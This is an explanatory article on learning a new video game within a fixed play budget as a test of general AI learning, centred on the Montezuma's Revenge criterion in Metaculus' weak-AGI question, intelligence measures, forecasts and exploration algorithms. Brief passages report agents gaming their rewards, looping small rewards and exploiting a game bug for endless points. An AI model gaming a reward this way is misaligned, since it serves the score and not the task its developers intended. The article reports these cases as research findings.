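# Learning a new video game within a fixed time budget as a test of general learning in AI

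## What the test claims and the terms it uses

Learning a new video game within a fixed time budget is a proposed test of general learning in artificial intelligence. The claim is that an agent (a program that observes a situation and chooses actions in it) shows general learning if it can learn an unfamiliar game in a limited amount of play. General learning is the ability to acquire new skills efficiently across many kinds of task, as opposed to already having them. The time budget is the limit on experience with the new game, measured in hours of play, screen images, actions or some other unit. The best-known version comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website, where one criterion requires a system to learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore its 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. Newer versions, such as ARC-AGI-3, use games made for the test.

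Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GameStore*, propose the same idea on a larger scale. They want to measure how well a machine learns a representative sample of all the games that people could design and enjoy, compared with a typical human player given the same amount of play. They chose games because people build them as small models of real activities, so a broad enough collection calls on most of the abilities that people use elsewhere. *Situation Perception* (2026) gives a reason for using games that applies even to one: a newcomer has to discover the rules by acting and failing. If water is deadly in one level and harmless in another, the player has to revise the rule and can't rely on a memorised pattern.

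Forecasters like such tests because a game has a score and a definite end, and anyone can time it. People can't settle a question like "when will AI be as intelligent as a person?" until they agree on what it means. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, included milestones of this kind: beating novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play, and matching a human novice at any new computer game in under ten minutes.

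Even when a game is scored, people can disagree about whether a program has met a human standard. AI Impacts' *Atari early* checks whether programs had met an Atari milestone that required them, without game-specific knowledge, to outperform professional game testers. The human scores for at least 49 games did seem to come from professional testers, but it was harder to tell how good those testers were. They had two hours to practise each game, and a casual search found higher scores online.

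### How an agent plays an Atari game

Most of the evidence on such tests comes from games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced software that runs these games on a modern computer and gives them all the same interface. The software sends the agent a frame, which is one screen image, 160 pixels wide and 210 high. The agent chooses one of 18 joystick actions (nine stick positions, with or without the button). The software then returns the next frame and a reward, usually the change in the game score. This repeats until the game ends, and then a new game starts. The agent typically isn't given the rules or a list of the objects on the screen.

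Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from such a reward signal. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes a common method in which the agent estimates how much reward will follow from each action in each situation, counting distant rewards for less than near ones. It mostly takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another at random. After each action, it adds the reward it received to its best estimate for the new situation and moves the old estimate a little towards that sum. At first the estimates are worthless, so the agent presses buttons more or less at random and learns little until it receives some reward.

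Atari games have far too many possible screens for a table to hold an estimate for each one. The Deep Q-Network (DQN), a program from DeepMind, instead computes the estimates with a neural network. Moufarek and Bolton (2026) write in *From Atari to EVE Online* that DQN learned 49 games from raw pixels without game-specific engineering.

The score is a convenient but imperfect reward. Machado and colleagues note that in some games an agent can maximise its score by repeating a loop of small rewards while ignoring what a human player would consider the point of the game. Counting the rooms explored instead avoids this particular problem.

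A network that starts from random settings has to learn everything from the test game. Pretraining is training on other games, recordings, text or images before the test begins, so that the network doesn't have to start from scratch. In *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021), for instance, an agent first trains on stored data from earlier play and then gets only a small amount of live play. Sample efficiency is how little experience of a task a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Transfer is the change in learning speed or skill on one task that comes from earlier training on others.

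### Frames, decisions and hours

Researchers state budgets in several units, such as hours of play, frames and decisions. An Atari game shows 60 frames a second, so an hour of play is 216,000 frames. Machado and colleagues report that researchers commonly have agents repeat each action for four or five frames. At four frames per action, an agent makes 15 decisions a second.

| Budget | Frames | Decisions, at four frames each | Hours of play |
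| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half an hour | 108,000 | 27,000 | 0.5 |
| 100,000 decisions | 400,000 | 100,000 | about 1.85 |
| 100 hours | 21.6 million | 5.4 million | 100 |
| 200 million frames | 200 million | 50 million | about 926 |

The half-hour budget appears in Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), a question that is separate from the 100-hour criterion and much stricter. The budget of 100,000 decisions defines Atari 100k, a set of 26 games for comparing agents that learn from little data. According to *Transformer-based World Models Are Happy With 100k Interactions* (2023), that is 500 times less than the 200 million frames usual in Atari research. Published conversions of the 200 million frames to hours differ slightly because of rounding. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) gives about 925 hours, and *Building Machines That Learn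 and Think Like People* (2016) gives 924.

These are hours of game time. Bellemare and colleagues' software can run at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times the speed of the console, so an agent can play 100 hours in one real hour if its own computation doesn't slow the game down.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

A high score at the end of training shows that an agent has a skill, but not how readily it would learn another. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) bases his account of intelligence on this difference. He argues that we can safely infer that a person who plays chess well is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player had to learn it with an ability that is also useful for other things. We can't infer the same of a chess program, because its developers may have written the skill in or supplied so much training data that even a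 poor learner would acquire it, both of which Chollet describes as ways to "buy" skill.

A program's score on a game depends on how much it has practiced, so any claim about its skill must state the amount of practice. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* reports that a later version of DQN reached around 46% of human performance on the Atari game Frostbite after 231 hours of practice, 19% after 116 hours, and below 3.5% after two hours. Random play gets about 1.5%.

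Chollet therefore defines the intelligence of a system as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", given its priors, its experience and the generalisation difficulty of the tasks. Leaving out an average over different possible courses of training, his formula comes to this:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) ]

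Value is how much weight the tester puts on a task. Priors, experience and generalisation difficulty are quantities of information, which Chollet measures by the lengths of computer programs. The reference point is the shortest program that plays a given game well enough. Priors are the share of that program that the system in effect already contains before training. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives in training, measured on the same scale. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the program still missing given both the system's starting state and the shortest program that would have been perfect in training. It is zero if what worked in training also works in the test. No general procedure can compute the length of a shortest program, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for producing a number.

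Suppose two agents reach the same score on the same new game, the first after two hours of play and the second after 924, roughly the amounts that a human tester and DQN had on each game. Suppose also, with invented figures, that both have the same generalisation difficulty and priors of 0.1, but that experience is 0.4 for the first agent and 1.9 for the second. Experience can total more than 1 because a slow learner has to receive the same information many times, and each repetition counts until the learner has absorbed it. Adding priors and experience gives denominators of 0.5 and 2.0, so the formula rates the first agent four times as high.

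Suppose the second agent trains on similar games beforehand, so that it too needs only two hours on the new one. Its experience falls to 0.4, but its priors rise, say to 0.6. The denominator is then 1.0, which alone would still put its value at half the first agent's. Its value is in fact lower than that, because generalisation difficulty also drops when a system starts with more of the answer. A test that counts only the time spent on the new game would rate the two agents the same.

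*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. That is probably enough for the game test, which is about general learning and does not need to settle what intelligence is.

An older measure treats experience differently. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and write it as a sum:

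Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which can be a game or any other problem that gives rewards and that a computer can simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, capped at 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments dominate the sum. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low because it does well in one complicated environment and fails in nearly all the others.

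This sum has no separate term for experience. Slow learning lowers an agent's score only through the reward it misses while it learns. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round with another that averages 0.2 for 80 rounds while it explores and then earns 1.0 per round. The quick agent leads by about 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the explorer leads by about 936 to 900 after 1,000. How much the slow start matters depends on how the environment spreads its rewards over time. Anything an agent learned before the first round does not count against it, because the definition places no limit on what is inside the agent. The pretrained agent in the earlier example therefore earns the same V on the new game as its rival if it plays exactly as well from the first frame on.

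*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the measure's breadth but rejects the use of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, to justify the weights. K is also impossible to compute exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. Chollet thinks that a single scale for all possible environments is the wrong goal, and that a measure of general ability has to refer to the range of tasks that people can learn.

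### The argument in four premises

A game test with a time budget is a cut-down version of Chollet's measure. It fixes the skill an agent has to reach, puts a ceiling on experience, and leaves priors, generalisation difficulty and the range of tasks to assumption. Written out, the argument runs:

1. Novelty: the game is new to the learner.
2. Budget: the limit counts the experience that matters.
3. Comparison: the human standard is fair.
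4. Generality: the result carries over to other tasks.

Conclusion: an agent that learns the game within the budget shows general learning.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If any of them is false, passing the test doesn't establish that the agent has general learning, though the agent may still have it.

A game is not new to an agent that has already played it or trained on recordings of it. A language model, which learns from very large amounts of text, may have trained on a walkthrough. Contamination is the usual name for having a test game, or descriptions of it, in a system's training data. Developers can also pass on their own knowledge of a game, which is why Chollet wants test tasks that neither the system nor its makers know in advance. Bellemare and colleagues took a step in this direction by tuning their agents on five games and evaluating them on 50 others. Machado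 and colleagues wrote that entirely new problems would be ideal but impractical, and warned that researchers could end up fitting their methods to the 60 or so games in the standard collection.

The budget premise is false if the agent does some of its learning outside the counted time. Pretraining is the obvious case. A smaller one is that DQN stored its frames and went over each about eight more times on average, and the 924 hours don't include that repetition. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argues that the count should include frames that an agent uses to train an internal model of the game. The premise also fails if the budget is loose, meaning large enough for a slow learner to pass with the help of earlier training on similar games.

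A limit of two hours or 100 hours means little without knowing how long people need, and the comparison premise is false if the human figure comes from the wrong people or the wrong conditions. The professional tester whose scores were the benchmark for DQN practiced each game for about two hours, but had probably played some of the games before. Machines may have advantages unrelated to learning, such as fast reactions. People bring a lifetime of knowledge that leads them to expect doors to need keys and enemies to chase them, while an agent that starts from random settings has no such knowledge.

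The premise of generality is false if systems that learn the test game quickly don't also learn other things quickly. Chollet holds that there is "no task X such that skill at X demonstrates intelligence", unless X is acquiring skills across a broad range of tasks. He asks test designers to show statistically what success on their test predicts. Games as a class may also be unrepresentative of other tasks. Moufarek and Bolton, who work on games at Google DeepMind, write that earlier research showed AI could master any game given a clear objective and enough training, and that the real world doesn't come with scores and rule books. Ying and colleagues try to support the premise by using many games instead of one, though they acknowledge that their first collection covers only casual digital games.

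## The Montezuma's Revenge criterion in AI forecasting

The 100-hour requirement is one of four in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), a question that Metaculus users have been answering since 18 January 2020. To forecast when someone will devise, test and publicly announce such a system, users spread probability over future dates. Metaculus combines their forecasts, and people usually quote the median, the date with half the probability on either side.

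Anthony defined "weakly general" by four tasks, all supposedly easy for a typical college-educated person. The system has to:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges chat by text and try to tell the program from a person;
- score 90% or more on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to;
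- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages;
- learn Montezuma's Revenge and explore its 24 rooms within the time budget.

A single "unified" system has to do all of this. It should be integrated enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress while it plays. Anthony wanted this requirement to exclude a bundle of specialised programs behind one interface.

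This clause rules out most programs that play Atari games well, because they can't do anything else. The system must also hold a conversation, so in practice it has to be a large language model that can take in images. Such a model is pretrained before it starts the game, while most Atari agents of 2020 started from random weights.

A public demonstration or a confident and credible statement from the developers can settle the question. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, Anthony and two AI experts Anthony chooses decide by majority vote.

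### What the wording leaves open

Montezuma's Revenge is a 1984 game in which the player steers an explorer through a pyramid, one room per screen. To meet the criterion, an AI system must learn the game from "just visual inputs and standard controls" and explore all 24 rooms in "the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play".

The word "learn" leaves it unclear whether the system must visibly improve. A reinforcement-learning agent gets better as it plays, but a language model might get through every room on its first attempt, using very little of its 100 hours. An observer then couldn't tell whether it had learned the game extremely fast or already knew how to play. It is also unclear how often the system must succeed. Anthony wants it to pass the Turing test "reliably" but doesn't use that word for the game, so one good run among many failures might be enough.

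"Just visual inputs" presumably rules out software that reads the explorer's position or the location of the keys from the console's memory. Taken literally, it also rules out the reward that most Atari agents receive, which isn't a visual input even though the score is also on the screen. Anthony probably didn't mean to ban the usual research interface.

Walkthroughs are a harder case. A model that has read a written guide to the game is disqualified if the phrase covers everything the system learns from, but not if it covers only what the system receives during play. The second reading is more plausible, because the same system has to pass a Turing test and will almost certainly have trained on a lot of text. Under the first, developers would have to find and delete every description of a four-decade-old game from the training data.

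In Atari research, the emulator (the program that imitates the console) routinely waits for the agent's next action before it continues the game. A model that thinks for half a minute before each move uses the same mechanism for longer. A purist could object because the Atari 2600 has no pause button, and stopping before each jump does make Montezuma's Revenge easier, since the jumps must be well timed. Restoring a saved copy of the game, as the original version of the exploration program Go-Explore does, is harder to defend because a player can't do it with the standard controls, a joystick and a button.

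The 24 rooms make up one level, and the game continues to further levels built on the same plan. Finishing a level doesn't establish that the system has explored all 24 rooms, because a player can finish without entering every one. "Explore" could mean entering every room in a single game or entering each at least once across all the games the system plays. An agent might see all 24 rooms over thousands of attempts without coming close to that in any one of them.

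The word "equivalent" suggests that the 100 hours are game time, however fast the emulator runs. Pauses would then not count toward the limit, because a paused game uses no frames. But if the limit is meant to match a person spending 100 hours at the console, the AI's thinking time during pauses might count too, since a human player has to think while the game is running.

It is also unclear whether hours spent training on recordings of people playing Montezuma's Revenge count toward the 100-hour limit. Training on other Atari games doesn't count under any natural reading, so a system could spend years of game time on similar platform games and still have its full 100 hours left.

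### The missing limit on earlier training

Anthony considered contamination for the exam. The original SAT requirement allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, and it allowed other mathematics problems if they were "arguably distinct" from SAT problems. A copy of the question from March 2026 apparently no longer includes the limit on SAT exams. Neither version has a corresponding rule for the game.

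The game requirement may lack a safeguard for novelty because the 100-hour limit seemed sufficient in January 2020. Limiting play limits nearly all the experience of an Atari agent that starts from random settings, but not that of a pretrained system. Of the four premises, the SAT limit protected novelty, whereas the game requirement sets a budget and assumes novelty.

The SAT rule would be easy to adapt. The training data could include at most a small, stated amount of material on Montezuma's Revenge, whether recordings or written guides, while other games would be allowed if they are arguably distinct. The word "arguably" would be hard to apply, since many platform games have ladders, keys and things that kill on contact. Compliance would also be difficult to check, because the developers of large models rarely publish their training data. But meeting this version would show more about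 a system's ability to learn.

### How other forecasts define the task

Other forecasts on Atari games set different limits. A 2016 AI Impacts survey of researchers included the milestone about professional game testers, which covers all Atari games. The survey also included the 20-minute item about beating novices, which likewise allows no game-specific knowledge.

| Forecast | Limit on play | Limit on earlier knowledge | Standard |
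| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weakly general AI (2020) | under 100 hours | none for the game | all 24 rooms |
| AI Impacts, all Atari games (2016) | none | no game-specific knowledge | professional testers |
| AI Impacts, half of Atari games (2016) | 20 minutes | no game-specific knowledge | novices |

The item on all Atari games limits what the program knows at the start but not how long it can play. The Montezuma criterion limits only playing time. The 20-minute item limits both, which makes it the closest of the three to Chollet's measure. Its 20 minutes amount to 72,000 frames, one three-hundredth of the Montezuma budget.

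In April 2020 Katja Grace of AI Impacts considered whether the item on all Atari games had come true. DeepMind had just announced that its program Agent57 beat the human baseline on all 57 games of the usual benchmark. Grace thought this probably satisfied the item. Agent57 had played a great deal, but that didn't matter because the item had no time budget.

Her title, *Atari early*, refers to the milestone arriving sooner than the respondents expected. She advised waiting for a few more results before concluding much from this. AI Impacts notes that StarCraft was a similar case. Programs seemed close, but as far as she knew, nobody had resolved the prediction exactly as stated.

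The survey also differed from Metaculus' question in asking when a task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Metaculus requires somebody to devise, test and announce the system. A model could thus have the ability for years without resolving the question, because nobody had run the game under the right conditions and published the result.

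Something similar may have happened with forecasts of the record score. Metaculus' *What will the highest score be, on Atari 2600 Montezuma's Revenge* covered the best result by January 2022 from any machine-learning model "un-augmented with domain knowledge", meaning without facts about the game supplied by its developers. The median forecast was about 81,000 points, and the answer was 43,800. Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model that is un-augmented* (2021) covered the best result by January 2023. The median from 35 forecasters was 1.08 million, with more than a third of the probability on scores above 1.5 million. The answer was 43,791, about 4% of the median.

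That figure was the lowest that forecasters could enter, which suggests that the record had not changed at all. The problem may have been harder than forecasters believed, or researchers may have lost interest in raising the score on a game that programs could already play well. The numbers are consistent with both explanations, and the same doubt applies to the Montezuma criterion until someone meets it.

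An earlier Metaculus question about the game itself, *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma’s Revenge?* (2017), closed in August 2018 with a last estimate of June 2019, from 90 forecasters. Go-Explore got through the first level later in 2018, though on far more than 100 hours of play. The forecasters were not far off about when AI would gain the skill, but a result that took so much practice is weak evidence about how quickly AI can learn.

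Newer questions are designed to make preparing for one particular game less useful. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, created a market on the play-money prediction site Manifold about whether an AI will be able to play a random computer game in 2028. If the game is really chosen at random, developers can't train for it in advance, although a popular game would still appear in a language model's training data.

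A commenter in the discussion of *Oh no, OpenAI hasn’t been meaningfully advancing the frontier* describes a market that goes about it differently. The AI may train on a wide range of video games, but it then has to transfer what it learned to a new genre. The market stood at 30%. The commenter compared this with a more demanding prediction, that a model would play games like Pokémon competently with no training for that purpose, purely from pretraining and from reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming. Another participant was pessimistic about current methods, and the commenter estimated what that view implied:

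0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 80% = 20%

Here 0.8 is the probability that the pessimism is right, which would give success a 5% chance, and 0.2 is the probability that it's wrong, which would give success an 80% chance. The commenter guessed that the same person might give the looser market about 30%. These are one person's rough numbers, but they suggest how much a forecast can depend on the rule about earlier training, and the Montezuma criterion has no such rule.

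### GPT-6 Astra plays the game

In September 2026, Joey Krug published a video of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, playing Montezuma's Revenge through level 3. The model paused to think. Krug doubted that the run met the detailed conditions of the question.

A successful run shows that Astra can play the game, but only a record of all its attempts, including the failed ones, can show that it learned the game and how long that took. The run went well past the first level, which is impressive, but Astra may not have explored all 24 of that level's rooms, because a player can skip some. The pauses don't matter if "real-time play" counts only game time, but they may if it also counts time spent paused. The run met the clause on visual inputs only if the harness (the software between the model and the game) passed on nothing but images of the screen.

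The Montezuma requirement doesn't restrict earlier training, so Astra could still qualify even if its training data included guides to the game, though that would count against the premise that the game was new to it. The requirement that the system be unified looks like less of an obstacle, since Astra is one model that can also talk and do mathematics, but a claim that it meets the full definition would also need results on the other three tasks.

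A run of Astra on Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game by Valve, shows what such a setup can involve. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, an enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had the model play through the whole game. The game stayed paused while Astra was thinking. When Astra sent a sequence of inputs, a modified tool unpaused the game, carried them out and paused it again. The model made 3,336 calls to outside software, at a nominal cost of $571.18.

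The full recordings last about 24 hours, and the version without the pauses lasts about two. Each call averages 26 seconds, of which roughly two are play. Both totals are under 100 hours, but for a longer game the difference could determine the result, because at the same ratio 100 hours on the clock would contain only about eight hours of play.

Astra received information about its character's position along with the screenshots. A run of Montezuma's Revenge with that kind of help would break the rule on visual inputs, though viewers might not notice from a video of the screen. CozyBlaze said people should not treat the Portal run as a benchmark, and the same caution seems right for Krug's video. To settle the matter, somebody would have to publish the harness and a log of every attempt, and count the rooms.

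### Movements in the forecast

The median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI has moved back and forth. In October 2022 it was 2028, and it later moved much earlier. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum was titled *Metaculus predicts weak AGI in 2 years and AGI in 10* (AGI is artificial general intelligence). When the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025, but the question was still open after that date.

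| Date of the forecast | Median date | Time still to go |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | 2028 | more than 5 years |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | about 2 years |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | about 2 years |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | about 10 months |

Astra and Krug's video both came out between the last two dates. They may well explain why the median moved almost a year earlier, but the figures alone aren't enough to confirm this.

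Several people have said that the question remains open because of the game. According to a second-hand account in Blockchain News, a news aggregator, Wharton School professor Ethan Mollick wrote in February 2026 that AI had met three of the four requirements and only the Atari game was left. In *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a test of OpenAI's computer-using agent Operator, whybyfire considers the question "resolved in spirit" since 2020, when GPT-3 and Agent57 appeared. But GPT-3 is a language model and Agent57 is a separate Atari agent, and the unified clause exists to exclude such combinations.

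The Manifold market was to resolve by whether industry experts agreed afterwards that weak AGI had arrived. One trader bet "no" because of Montezuma's Revenge and the unified clause, though the resolution didn't depend on either. Another user refused to bet because such experts are biased. Anthony's list avoids that problem but ties a broad question to a few narrow tasks.

The 1,800 or so forecasters probably don't all have the game in mind. In October 2025, Anthony's question came with a list of factors that users thought might influence the forecast. The two with the most votes were a Chinese war over Taiwan, with 27, and an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna, with 22. None of the top factors mentioned Montezuma's Revenge. Critics of the question have complained for years that people base their forecasts on the headline without reading the criteria.

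In November 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for an AI learning Montezuma's Revenge in less than 30 minutes was 29 April 2026. The median for weakly general AI at about that time was a year and a half later, even though that question allows 100 hours to learn the game. If both forecasts were right, learning the game would not be what delays weakly general AI. But the gap could also arise because a specialised Atari agent might satisfy the half-hour question but not the weakly general AI question, which requires a unified system, or because only 62 people had answered the half-hour question.

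Those 62 forecasters also don't seem to have updated very often. In December 2024, Metaculus's half-hour median was 27 July 2025, about seven months away. By August 2025, Metaculus reported a median of 28 February 2026, with a quarter of the probability on dates before 27 March 2025, which had already passed. Over the eleven months to November 2025, the median moved nine months later. New forecasts seem to have kept pushing the date back while old ones were still counted.

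The main question shows the same thing in a milder form. On 26 October 2026 Metaculus still listed it as open, with the middle half of the probability between 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. So a quarter of the probability was on dates more than a month in the past. Some of that is probably left over from old forecasts, and some may come from people who believe a system already meets the definition and expect the question to resolve to a past date.

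## How programs learned to play Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts in the top row of a pyramid and completes the level by reaching a treasure room at one end of the bottom row. To leave the first room, the player has to go down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull, climb a third ladder to a key, and then go back with the key to open one of two doors. The player scores no points until reaching the key, and most mistakes on the way to it are fatal.

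An agent that presses buttons at random must complete this whole sequence by chance before it has any reward to learn from. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) expresses the chance of getting the key as the product of the chances of getting through each of the five stages. If random play got through each stage one time in ten (an invented figure), it would reach the key once in 100,000 attempts, and a sixth such stage would make that once in a million. The time a random player needs grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

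*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that a random agent finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and gets out of the first room once every few million. If a step is one decision, 300,000 steps take about five and a half hours of play and 3 million take about 56 hours. A random player could therefore spend most of a 100-hour budget getting out of the first room once.

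DQN did well on many other Atari games but scored almost nothing on Montezuma's Revenge. As a baseline in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016), it averaged 0.02 points after 200 million frames. Burda and colleagues give the average human score as 4,753. Later agents with no special method of exploration scored about 2,500 points at best. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reports that some of these agents used as many as 22 billion frames, or more than eleven years of play, and still didn't finish the first level.

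The rest of the level contains four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door but works only once. The treasure room is behind two doors, so the player has to save two keys for them by leaving two other doors shut, even though those are easier to find and opening them earns points immediately. An agent that takes each reward as soon as it can will not have enough keys left to reach the treasure room.

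### Bonuses for unfamiliar screens

Researchers can make up for the lack of points by giving the agent an extra reward, called an exploration bonus, whenever it reaches something it has seldom seen. In a small maze, the bonus could be 1/√N, where N is the number of earlier visits to a place. This doesn't work directly in an Atari game because exactly the same screen hardly ever appears twice, so N is almost always zero.

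Bellemare and colleagues replaced N with an estimate they call a pseudo-count. Their program shrinks each screen to a grey image of 42 by 42 pixels and uses a statistical model to give it a probability, based on the screens the agent has seen so far. Call this probability ρ. The model then trains on the screen once and gives it a new, higher probability, ρ′. If the model were simply counting, ρ would be N/n and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the total number of screens. Solving these two equations for N gives the pseudo-count:

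N = ρ(1 − ρ′) ÷ (ρ′ − ρ)

A large jump from ρ to ρ′ means few earlier screens resembled this one. If the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.03, the pseudo-count N is about 1.9. If it rises only to 0.0201, N is about 196. The bonus is 0.05 ÷ √(N + 0.01), which is 0.036 in the first case and 0.0036 in the second. For a completely new screen, the bonus is 0.5.

After 50 million frames, or about 231 hours of play, the agent with the bonus had seen 15 rooms, while the same agent without it had seen two. The average score with the bonus was 2,461 at that point and 3,439 after 100 million frames, and one run consistently reached 6,600. The agent worked from the screen and the score. The researchers read the room number from the console's memory to map the agent's progress, but didn't give the number to the agent.

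Some of the later gains from exploration bonuses came from stronger learning programs rather than better bonuses. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) combined several bonuses with the same stronger program, Rainbow. The pseudo-count bonus then reached 5,000 points within 200 million frames, matching more recent bonuses. Every method beat its originally reported score, mostly because the original learning programs were weaker. How a program treats a lost life can also affect its score. Bellemare and colleagues also tried their bonus with another learning program, A3C, which averaged 143 points when each lost life counted as the end of a game and 1,127 when it didn't.

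### Starting near the end of a demonstration

In July 2018 OpenAI avoided most of the exploration problem by using a recording of one person playing the game. Training began with the agent near the end of the recording. Once the agent matched or beat the person's score on the rest of the recording in at least 20% of its attempts, the program moved the starting point slightly earlier. It repeated this until the agent was playing from the start of the game without the recording.

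In the first room, for example, the agent starts right in front of the key and needs only one jump. Next it starts halfway up the ladder, then just before the skull, then on the rope. Each time, it has already learned how to continue from the previous starting point, so it only has to find a short new piece by chance. The time needed to learn the whole sequence grows in proportion to its length, whereas with random exploration from the beginning it grows exponentially.

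The agent scored 74,500, more than twice the average of 34,900 that Ecoffet and colleagues give for human experts, though some training runs failed altogether. The agent also depended heavily on the game going as expected. When the emulator had a 25% chance of repeating the agent's last action at every frame, the average score fell to about 10,000. Researchers use these repeats, called sticky actions, to stop agents from succeeding with a memorised sequence. Human players also do worse with such disturbances, though OpenAI had the impression that they lose less.

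DeepMind had recently trained agents on the same game by having them imitate a person, in one case from a YouTube video. Those agents always started from the beginning of the game, whereas OpenAI's method needs an emulator that can jump to any point in the recording. With both methods, a person had already done the exploring, so although the agent still had a lot to learn, the game was not new to it in the sense the novelty premise requires.

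### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, went back to exploration bonuses and found a simpler way to detect unfamiliar screens. Their method, random network distillation, uses two neural networks. One has fixed random settings and turns each screen into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. The other learns to predict those numbers from the screens the agent has visited. Its error shrinks on the kinds of screen it has trained on often and stays large on the rest, so the error can serve as the bonus.

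Other researchers had based bonuses on errors in predicting what comes next. An agent with such a bonus can get stuck in front of anything random, such as a television showing static, because its predictions never improve. Burda and colleagues saw this happen in Montezuma's Revenge. With sticky actions, an agent near the edge of a room can't predict whether one more step will take it into the next room, and the agent they tested with this kind of bonus went back and forth between two rooms. In random network distillation, the numbers that the second network has to predict depend only on the current screen, not on chance. That method averaged 8,152 points, against 400 for the agent with the older bonus.

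They also let the bonus continue past the end of a game. A person who tries a risky jump to reach a suspected secret room only has to replay the earlier part of the game if the jump fails. But an agent that treats the end of a game as the end of all reward will avoid such jumps. Without access to the score, agents with the continuing bonus regularly found more than half of the rooms, and one found 21.

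When the program was also given the score, one run visited all 24 rooms and finished the first level once, with a best score of 17,500. The average for that setting was 7,570 after 1.6 billion frames. That run probably met the exploration part of the Montezuma criterion, if rooms visited in different games can be added together, but 1.6 billion frames are about 7,400 hours of play, 74 times the limit. A larger experiment ran 1,024 copies of the game at once for 16 billion frames, more than eight years of play, and raised the average only to 10,070.

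The agent rarely solved the problem of the keys. It got points for opening the nearest doors, and the bonus for what lay behind the last two was too small and too distant to make up for the points lost by leaving the nearer doors shut. Once it had collected all the points it could get reliably, it often jumped back and forth over a skull or walked between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that the bonus for dangerous situations stays high because they are hard to get into and so remain rare in the agent's experience.

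### Go-Explore

Stanley and Clune (2018), in *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, announced a program from Uber AI Labs that takes a different approach. Its developers thought that agents with exploration bonuses had two weaknesses. Such an agent may leave a promising area for another and have no reason to return, because it has already used up the bonus along the way. Even when it tries to return, the random actions it takes to explore can spoil a long, exact sequence of moves.

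Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has reached. In the version without game-specific knowledge, it shrinks each screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels with a handful of shades, and all screens that look the same at that resolution count as one place, or "cell". It then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a cell from the archive, with a preference for promising ones, such as those it has seldom visited.
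2. Return to that cell by loading a saved state of the emulator.
3. Explore from there with up to 100 random actions, usually repeating the previous one.
4. Add any new cells to the archive, with the route to each and a saved state. If the route to a known cell has a higher score than the old one, or the same score in fewer steps, replace the old route.

This phase uses no neural network. After 1.2 billion frames, Go-Explore had visited an average of 35 rooms, some of them on the second level, and had finished the first level in 57 of 100 runs. Those runs took an average of 640 million frames to finish the level.

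The routes are fixed lists of button presses, and a slight change in the game's timing makes them useless. In the second phase, the developers therefore train neural networks with OpenAI's method of starting near the end of a demonstration, using routes from the archive as the demonstrations. They add random delays and sticky actions so that the networks have to react to the screen. The resulting networks averaged 43,763 points.

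The second phase took an average of 4.35 billion frames, several times as many as the first. Each network also learned from ten routes, each from a separate run of 1.2 billion frames. The exploration behind a single network therefore adds up to 12 billion frames if all ten runs are counted, not including the runs that never finished the first level.

In 51 of the 57 successful runs, the best-scoring route relied on a bug. A certain sequence of actions keeps the explorer in the treasure room, where gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing. Ecoffet and colleagues removed these routes before training the networks, so the bug didn't inflate the final scores.

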